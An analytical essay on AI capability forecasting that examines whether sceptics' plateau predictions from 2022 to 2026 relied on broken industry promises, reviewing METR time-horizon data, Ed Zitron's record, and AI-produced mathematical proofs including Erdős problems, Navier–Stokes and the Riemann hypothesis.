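Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* warns about people with good records of dismissing things. One of its characters is a futurist who denies every technology company's press release and beats all other forecasters. Alexander says he could be replaced by a rock carved with the words "nothing ever changes or is interesting". The futurist says the same thing whether or not an invention is real, so his denials have a likelihood ratio of 1. Anyone who ignores a company because it announces inventions whether or not they are real should ignore him for the same reason.

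Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *Rock is Strong* and objects that the futurist would not rank first if anybody scored the forecasts. The futurist gives every possible change almost no chance, so his score would be ruined as soon as one happened.

A futurist who dismisses every promised change could keep a respectable Brier score for a long time, although Mowshowitz expected both the Brier and logarithmic scores to collapse. If companies announce 100 great changes and five happen, a futurist who gave each a 0.1 percent chance and a rival who gave each 5 percent both correctly expected failure 95 times. The logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes severely, gives the futurist 34.6 penalty points and the rival 19.9. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, gives 0.050 and 0.048, so the futurist does only slightly worse.

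Mowshowitz still thinks the rock is useful. He imagines it on the desk of the best superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate predictions) as a reminder not to get overexcited. Used this way, it is a low prior, which is sensible for most press releases. But it misleads people who count it twice. If ten commentators dismiss an announcement because most announcements are hype, a listener who already had a low prior has learned nothing from them.

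### Mistakes in both directions

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Williams (2026) gives this example in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* and thinks the forecasting record on AI's abilities favours the enthusiasts over many of their critics.

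Events with a 2.3 percent chance happen about once in 43 times. Still, a forecaster who had said 30 percent would have given this outcome thirteen times the probability, so the result is fairly strong evidence for whatever reasoning led to the higher number. The superforecasters also had no AI product to sell, so ignoring boosters would not have protected anyone from their mistake. But this is one question, which Williams chose knowing the answer, and a list of hits chosen afterwards is as unreliable as a list of misses chosen the same way.

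Williams is sceptical of what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, quickly become far more capable than any person, and transform the world soon afterwards. He starts out thinking this unlikely, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he thinks a responsible sceptic has to accept that AI is improving rapidly, and should not confidently predict that it is about to stall. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the change will be slower, more uneven and more gradual than enthusiasts expect, not that they are wrong about its direction, and he admits that none of these arguments is decisive.

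Very slow progress is hard to tell from a plateau, so a sceptic who predicts slower progress should say how much slower. Old promises can help with that estimate. Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Brin predicted that driverless cars would reach the public within five years, and they took eight. If a new promise of five years slipped by similar proportions, the result would arrive in eight to twenty years. Even that range is probably too optimistic, because it comes only from promises that somebody eventually kept.

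## How plateau forecasts from 2022 to 2026 used missed promises, and how they fared

People who forecast a plateau leave a record that others can check, just as boosters do. Three notable episodes are an essay of March 2022, leaks from AI companies in November 2024, and the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. To test how much an argument depended on broken promises, one can remove them and see whether it still holds.

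### Marcus's essay of 2022

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus in 2022, when GPT-3 was perhaps the best-known AI system. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". The essay opens with Hinton's remark about radiologists. It then turns to IBM's Watson, "once pitched as a revolution in medicine, more recently sold for parts", and to the humanoid robot that Tesla announced in 2021 using a person in a costume.

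Marcus based the forecast on technical evidence. OpenAI researchers had found "scaling laws", by which language models improve steadily as developers train them on more data. Marcus objected that the models were improving steadily at predicting words, which might have little to do with understanding. He also noted that a scaling law is only an observed trend and might stop holding. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere had tested models larger than GPT-3 and found that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus and a colleague had also given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died.

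The essay's technical evidence would hold without the examples of Hinton, Watson and the robot, but the examples alone would be just a list of failures by different companies using different methods.

Marcus also claimed less than his title suggests. He hedged the forecast with "may" and "perhaps", and applied it to only one method. He wanted researchers to combine deep learning with symbols, the explicit codes and rules of older AI. He cited a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries at the computer game NetHack by 3 to 1. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI".

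OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after Marcus's essay and reported that it scored 40 percent higher than GPT-3.5 on internal tests of factual accuracy. Marcus had thought scaling was failing to improve a similar ability. One reader pointed out in Marcus's own newsletter that GPT-4 was a significant advance over GPT-3. The warning about diminishing returns was therefore at least premature. The claim about scaling is harder to judge because developers went on to combine scale with other methods, such as training models to work through problems at length and letting them run code. Marcus can call some of this the hybrid he asked for, and a supporter of deep learning can reply that a neural network still chooses every step.

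### The leaks of November 2024

The next doubts came from inside the industry. On 9 November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection.

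Forecasts of a plateau based on OpenAI's Orion model relied on technical evidence and almost not at all on broken promises. Much of that evidence came second-hand from unnamed people describing unfinished models. OpenAI had not announced Orion, so it had made no public promise about it, and the model had fallen short only of the company's private hopes. Sam Altman responded by posting "there is no wall". He turned out to be right, but his post was very weak evidence because he ran the company.

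Sutskever's limited claim about pre-training held up reasonably well. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". But by then OpenAI had another way to improve its models, called reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct answers so that they learned to reason at length before replying.

In December 2024, about six weeks after the first leak, OpenAI announced a model trained this way, o3. It reported a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored under 2 percent. Epoch later measured the version that OpenAI released at about 10 percent, so the announcement had overstated the product's performance, but even this lower score was at least five times that of earlier models. Anyone who had concluded from the leaks that AI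 as a whole had levelled off was wrong by the end of the year.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-5 varied. Marcus noticed that Altman had made a remark about plateaus and conceded that nobody knew how GPT-5 would turn out. In February 2025 Altman described it as a system that would combine technologies OpenAI already had, including o3. OpenAI kept that modest promise. Altman's tone changed closer to the launch. In July he compared the mood among AI developers to that of the scientists who built the atomic bomb, and on the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. At the launch on 7 August he said that using GPT-5 was like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject.

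The GPT-5 launch went badly. Some of OpenAI's charts had bars of the wrong height. The software that chooses between quick and slow answers broke down, which Altman admitted made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI also withdrew older models that people liked, and had to bring one back.

Commentators then differed widely in how much they relied on promises and how much on evidence. The Bloomberg Government column about losing faith in AGI relied mostly on Altman's promises, and without them it would have had little to cite except a poor launch. Newport's comparison of GPT-5 with earlier models did not depend on what Altman had promised.

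The most careful assessment, and one of the narrowest, was *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, under which AI might by August have been completing programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. That didn't happen, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, but judged that progress had still been somewhat faster than its historical rate. A reader disappointed by GPT-5 could accept this assessment without expecting a plateau.

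### The time horizon

Greenblatt was using a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here P is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes, since it usually works several times faster than a person.

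GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If *β* were 1, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long, about 34 minutes, and 20 percent of the time on tasks of about nine hours. Real results vary more among tasks of similar length than the curve implies. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

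The table compares METR's measurements with two alternatives. Both start from one hour in March 2025, and the slower pace of growth uses Greenblatt's figure of 210 days for the historical doubling time.

| Date | Measured horizon | If growth had kept its historical pace | If progress had stopped in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 1 hour |
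| November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 7 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour |

GPT-5 was therefore ahead of the old trend and far behind the eight hours that optimists had thought possible.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) made the last measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, putting the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. They used newer and harder tasks because METR's older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lee (2026) had warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete for a similar reason. METR also had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks. If those estimates were 3.6 times too high, the 27-hour horizon would fall to 7.5 hours, in line with the historical trend. The estimates would have to be almost twelve times too high for the horizon to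 fall to GPT-5's level, which would mean a real plateau.

Insiders were also too pessimistic. In mid-January, a METR researcher made forecasts for 2026. The next month, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts already seemed "much too conservative".

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. METR was cautious from the start. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said that AI could not yet reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and that it was unclear how the measure related to practical impact.

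The gap between such tests and ordinary work is now the sceptics' best evidence about capability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six leading models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

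AI also does worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rated the best recent attempts "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing, though much more slowly than the charts predicted. This evidence supports a forecast of slower and patchier progress in real work, but not the stronger claim that AI has stopped improving.

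### FrontierMath and the pace at Anthropic

The clearest test of the 2025 forecasts is in mathematics. Epoch added a fourth, hardest tier to FrontierMath in July of that year, a month before GPT-5, and the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The revision means the two scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible revision could account for most of a 92-point rise. The benchmark covers only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it can't settle the argument about judgement.

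According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated in a November 2026 study that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic had also recently sold shares to the public, so an estimate of rapid progress was in its interest.

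However, Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own staff had not expected such a large acceleration. Mowshowitz also concedes that someone looking only at the models Anthropic has released could make a weaker case, that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise continued at the same rate. A reader who completely distrusts the redacted study can accept this weaker case, which still includes no plateau.

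### Zitron's case and Luu's audit

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, made more use of broken promises about AI than any other forecaster. He is also a publicist, mostly for technology companies, including some in AI (Longreads, 2025). In late August 2025, soon after the disappointment over GPT-5, he published a 16,000-word guide to arguing with AI boosters.

Some of the advice is sound. Zitron tells readers to ask boosters for a date when they say what AI will do, "then call them on that date". He also reasonably objects that companies had stretched the word "agent" to mean an AI that can do an entire job. But he concludes that agents "don't work at all", and then cites research by the software company Salesforce in which they completed about 58 percent of single-step tasks and 35 percent of tasks with several steps. Those figures undercut the claim that agents can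 do an entire job, but they also contradict his conclusion. And because they come from a single period, they don't show whether agents were improving.

The programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and concluded that the predictions that had come due were generally wrong. Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that somebody should have been fired over it, but the app reached 750 million. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025.

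Zitron also argued in 2024 that models had reached their limit because they would keep making things up as often as they did then. Luu noted the same year that programmers could already get around much of the problem by having the AI rewrite its code until it ran and passed its tests. Companies later built this method into their products. The model could still make mistakes, but running and testing the code could catch them, which Zitron had not taken into account.

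Luu does not claim that the record is complete. ChatGPT compiled the list of predictions, and Luu read the posts it linked to, discarded the predictions ChatGPT had misread, and scored the rest. Nobody else scored them, and one correction after publication concerned which OpenAI model Zitron had meant. Luu left out predictions that have not yet come due, such as that AGI will never arrive, and others that were too vague or too safe to test, such as that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which it did raise. Luu also left out most of Zitron's statements about the present, such as his claim in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

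Luu may also be a harsh grader. Luu scores the booster Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent on predictions for which Kurzweil claimed 86 percent, while the volunteers who graded Kurzweil for Armstrong and colleagues were much more generous. Another grader might be more generous to Zitron too, but only a very lenient one would count the forecasts about capability as correct. Luu judges those forecasts wrong without relying on METR's chart, which Luu considers misleading.

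Zitron came to forecast like the people he attacks. He kept predicting the end of AI progress and moving the date, and Luu compares him to Kurzweil, who did the same with predictions of extremely fast progress. After several misses, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and from then on he made fewer checkable predictions.

### When the money lags behind

Sceptics have been more accurate about AI's financial returns than about its capabilities. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. The fund managers' doubts about AI spending that autumn were therefore reasonable, regardless of how capable the models were.

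Capability can rise steeply while profits stay flat. Suppose a company wants AI to process insurance claims in ten steps, and one wrong step ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish about 11 percent of claims correctly. A better model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about 60 percent correctly. But staff still have to check every claim because they can't tell which 40 percent are wrong, so the company may save almost nothing. A manager could then truthfully report that neither system made a difference to profit. McKinsey's figure can also hide growth because it measures how many companies see an effect, not how large the effect is.

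Zitron's guide shows how a claim about payoff turns into one about capability. He begins with an MIT study which reported that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, a finding about money. A few paragraphs later he shortens it to the claim that the products don't do what they're meant to do, which could refer to payoff or capability. Yet the researchers had listed as a myth the idea that model quality was among the biggest things holding AI back. They blamed tools that don't learn from use and don't fit into the way people work. Zitron summed this up as "the thing that's holding AI back is that it sucks". He has a point, since an inability to learn on the job is a real shortcoming, but a model can have it while improving quickly at everything else.

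Zitron handles evidence of improvement the same way. If a booster mentions that an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad, he tells readers to ask what practical uses this has opened up. That is a fair question for an investor, but it doesn't address the claim that AI has become more powerful, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the result is no evidence of progress.

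An accountant might say "AI doesn't work" to mean that a project lost money, and a listener can easily take it to mean that the AI can't do the task. Boosters make the reverse mistake when they answer a question about profits with a benchmark score.

### Cause or company?

All three episodes followed news about models, not the passing of a promised date. Marcus was responding to research on scaling, reporters in 2024 to accounts of Orion, and critics in August 2025 to a product they could try themselves. The 2024 leaks show most clearly that people can start believing progress has stalled without a broken promise, because talk of a plateau spread through the industry and the press when OpenAI had no public promise to break.

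The promises probably mattered in 2025, but nobody can say how much, because the launch was faulty, users lost popular older models, and there really was no large jump, all in the same week.

Luu found the clearest use of broken promises among people defending a forecast that had already failed. After reading many online discussions of Zitron, Luu reported that a common type of reply to people who pointed out his mistakes was "but what about all the AI hypists who are wrong?" Others insisted that Zitron was merely early, as boosters say about driverless cars. After publishing the audit, Luu also heard from readers who maintained that models had not improved since 2023 or 2024.

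People who argue online or write to a blogger are not typical, and they have other reasons to keep believing in a plateau. Reddit users said, for example, that Zitron's forum banned people who posted signs of progress. Still, the replies suggest that the boosters' record helps people keep believing in a plateau more than it persuades them of one. Someone who already thinks that AI has stalled can answer every new result by citing old exaggerations, without examining the result.

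## Mathematics: a withdrawn claim in 2025 and the proofs of 2026

In mathematics, outsiders can often check an AI company's announcement within days. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive withdrew a well-known false claim about what the company's AI had solved. Over the next thirteen months, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Some mathematicians judged both the false claim and the real results.

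The false claim was about the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left thousands of questions in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. When Bloom marked a problem "open", he meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved it. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025. They added that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems others had already solved.

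### How a literature search became a breakthrough

On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Sellke reported similar finds for ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all had been open for decades.

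Bubeck's post could hardly mislead anyone, since he put "solved" in quotation marks and gave the age of the solution. Sellke's "listed as open" accurately described the problems' status on Bloom's website, but readers had to know what Bloom meant by "open". Weil replaced it with "previously unsolved", which was false. The phrase "found solutions" made this mistake easier, because it can mean either finding published solutions or working out new ones. Weil later said he had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. This is plausible, although The Decoder points out that Bubeck used the same ambiguous phrase and knew what GPT-5 had done.

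Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI's staff had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Unlike Bloom, Hassabis and LeCun worked for OpenAI's competitors. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, quotes Bloom as also saying that GPT-5's literature search was "already useful and impressive enough". Weil deleted the post. Sawhney and Sellke's chapter, published the next month, correctly said that GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems. The partial progress also came from existing papers.

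In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2025) took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The episode was good evidence that OpenAI's executives did not check their posts carefully, but very weak evidence about superintelligence. If anything, GPT-5's ability to find papers that a specialist had missed was a small point in OpenAI's favour. Olson also wrote that the model had "regurgitated" other people's answers "as its own", but Weil, not the model, presented them as new.

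### The first new solutions

In December 2025 two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that AI had solved problem 333 and that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first Erdős problem AI had solved by itself before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on Bloom's site to search the literature more carefully.

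Barreto and Price succeeded less than two weeks later with problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how they did it. On 4 January Barreto posted a proof, but the site's users decided that Erdős had intended a different version of the problem. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version too. On 6 January Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, turned the new argument into a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Nobody found an earlier solution, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it. Another problem that AI "solved" that month, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

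Google DeepMind's work in January helps explain why people kept mistaking old results for new ones. A team used Gemini to search for solutions to 700 problems that Bloom had marked open. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, reports that of 200 candidate solutions the team graded, only 13 (6.5 percent) were "meaningfully correct". Most of those 13 were already in the literature, eight according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) and nine according to Quanta. So only four or five of the 200 candidates, or 2 to 2.5 percent, were both correct and new.

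The results then improved. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. In the same month, Barreto and Price published a solution to problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The method came from an idea in GPT-5.4 Pro's output. Several accomplished mathematicians, including Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known mathematician alive, worked with them on the paper despite their Christmas mistake.

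### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of a million points, spaced one unit apart, has 1,998,000 such pairs, or about two for every point. Erdős knew that other arrangements do somewhat better, but conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. For any exponent larger than 1, such as 1.01, the largest possible number of pairs among *n* points should eventually stay below *n* raised to that exponent. OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit for some exponent larger than 1. It used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

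OpenAI released the proof alongside *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), in which nine mathematicians gave a shorter version that they had checked themselves. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the AI's paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, called it "a really impressive piece of work". He announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, so his praise may count for a little less, but the other eight also endorsed the proof.

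Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, was also among the nine. He called the AI's proof "completely valid", according to a summary of the Guardian's report in *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*, and added that people had significantly improved it. Bloom and three other mathematicians later used related techniques to disprove one version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

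On 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model, which it had not yet released, had produced results on ten more open problems. This time it supplied Lean proofs for all ten.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow that obeys the equations could "blow up", meaning reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute included this question among its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case that the official problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours.

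OpenAI described the result to reporters on a call before publishing anything. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, objected that a mathematical claim is not a result until someone can check it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on closely related equations, had already published Lean files that anyone could run. The objection was fair, but by the next day OpenAI's 166-page paper was public, and Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was discussing the 17 hours it had taken OpenAI to verify the proof in Lean. Cook estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to translate the paper into Lean by hand, assuming that a page of research takes twenty times as much work as a page of a textbook. The estimate is rough, and comparing it with the 17 hours sets human labour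 against elapsed time on a computer, but it suggests why few people had checked long proofs this way.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, as Kai Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In their proof, the fluid blows up without an outside force. Hardly anyone noticed, because Alpöge released another proof the same day.

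### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the spacing of the prime numbers to the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs for which it equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis states that all these zeros, apart from some easily described ones, lie on a single line. It was widely considered the most important unsolved problem in mathematics.

AI approached the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026 Anthropic published a result about the zeta function that Claude had found after being asked to work on the hypothesis itself. Anthropic stated plainly that Claude had not resolved the hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that it was no closer to a solution than a week before. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker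 version of the hypothesis and that human experts had worked through the argument.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. People had reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market only the day before. 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, says some people questioned whether the proof was real and the motive commercial, and that betting markets were split. Alpöge admitted the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive.

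Volunteers from the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, settled the question of truth within about a day. They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, so nobody could have chosen the tests to suit this proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results:

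1. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and not some easier one with a similar name.
4. Lean's own checker and several others, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

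Claude had written one of these checkers, con-leche, but it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound, and checkers by other people gave the same answer. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the results Alpöge also announced about a generalised version.

### True, new, whose, and worth having

People who doubted these results were asking at least four separate questions.

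| Result | Is it true? | Is it new? | Who did it? | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | Yes | No | Earlier mathematicians, whose papers GPT-5 found | Useful as a literature search |
| Problem 728, January 2026 | Yes, machine-checked | Yes, as far as anyone knows | AI, with people choosing the problem and settling its wording | Minor |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Yes, nine mathematicians checked it | Yes | OpenAI's model, with later improvements by people | Yes, it led to other results |
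| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Yes, machine-checked | Yes | Disputed | Famous question, hard to learn from so far |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Yes, machine-checked | Yes | Alpöge and Claude | The most famous question, and nobody yet understands the proof |

Proof checking can show that a proof is correct but not that it is new, so it would not have caught Weil's mistake. If somebody had translated the ten solutions of October 2025 into Lean, they could all have passed, because the problem was that they had already been published. Only a literature search could reveal that, and a search can easily miss something when the problem is obscure. The risk is much lower for famous problems. A published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem with a million-dollar prize, would not have been overlooked.

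A Lean file also contains no record of where its ideas came from, so it could not settle the dispute over Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his work with Alpöge and adopted their method. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof uses a similar method, and that OpenAI developed it after the date when Buckmaster says the company heard about his work. Bubeck replied, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach first, so the similarity alone does not prove copying.

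Both sides agree that a rumour played some part. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it began work on 1 September after hearing that two Millennium problems had been solved. The company then tried all the open ones, and spent 130 billion of its 300 billion output tokens (the units of text a model produces) on Navier–Stokes. Even if Bubeck is right about the prompts, hearing that somebody has just solved a problem helps a great deal, because it means the search is probably worth paying for. Buckmaster also said that OpenAI offered to make him an author if he dropped Alpöge. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising the AI companies' "misaligned goals". All this is a good reason to think less of OpenAI's conduct,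 but it does not make its AI any less capable.

The same NPR report includes the complaint about value. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his research, said the paper was "not written for humans", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The Riemann proof is even harder to read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

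De Toffoli and Duede make this complaint a matter of definition in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, Alpöge's 17 million lines are not yet a proof. They have a point about what mathematicians want, since a bare "yes" to the Riemann hypothesis would disappoint most people who have worked on it. But "empty" goes too far, because mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and all of these now hold without that assumption. People have also understood the unit distance and quasi-Riemann proofs and learned from them, so AI proofs are not always opaque.

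More importantly for judging AI, the complaint is based on the assumption that the result is correct. A machine that answers a question people failed to answer for 167 years has a remarkable ability, even if it explains itself badly. A reader who sees only the quotation marks around "proof" in the title could easily conclude that the AI had failed, which would be the same mistake as taking a report of low profits to mean that the technology does not work.

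### Did the 2025 error delay acceptance?

Weil's withdrawn claim delayed acceptance among mathematicians by a few days at most, and possibly not at all. Problem 728 took two days, mostly because of the wording. The unit distance result was released with its reviews. Critics could complain for about a day that nobody had seen the Navier–Stokes proof, and the Riemann proof had its certificate in about a day. Even these short waits are hard to blame on Weil, because mathematicians would have wanted to check a million-dollar proof whatever he had posted. The suspicions people voiced about the Riemann proof concerned another company and its share sale. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, greeted the news with "Huge news, if true", which is a sensible response to any such claim on its first day.

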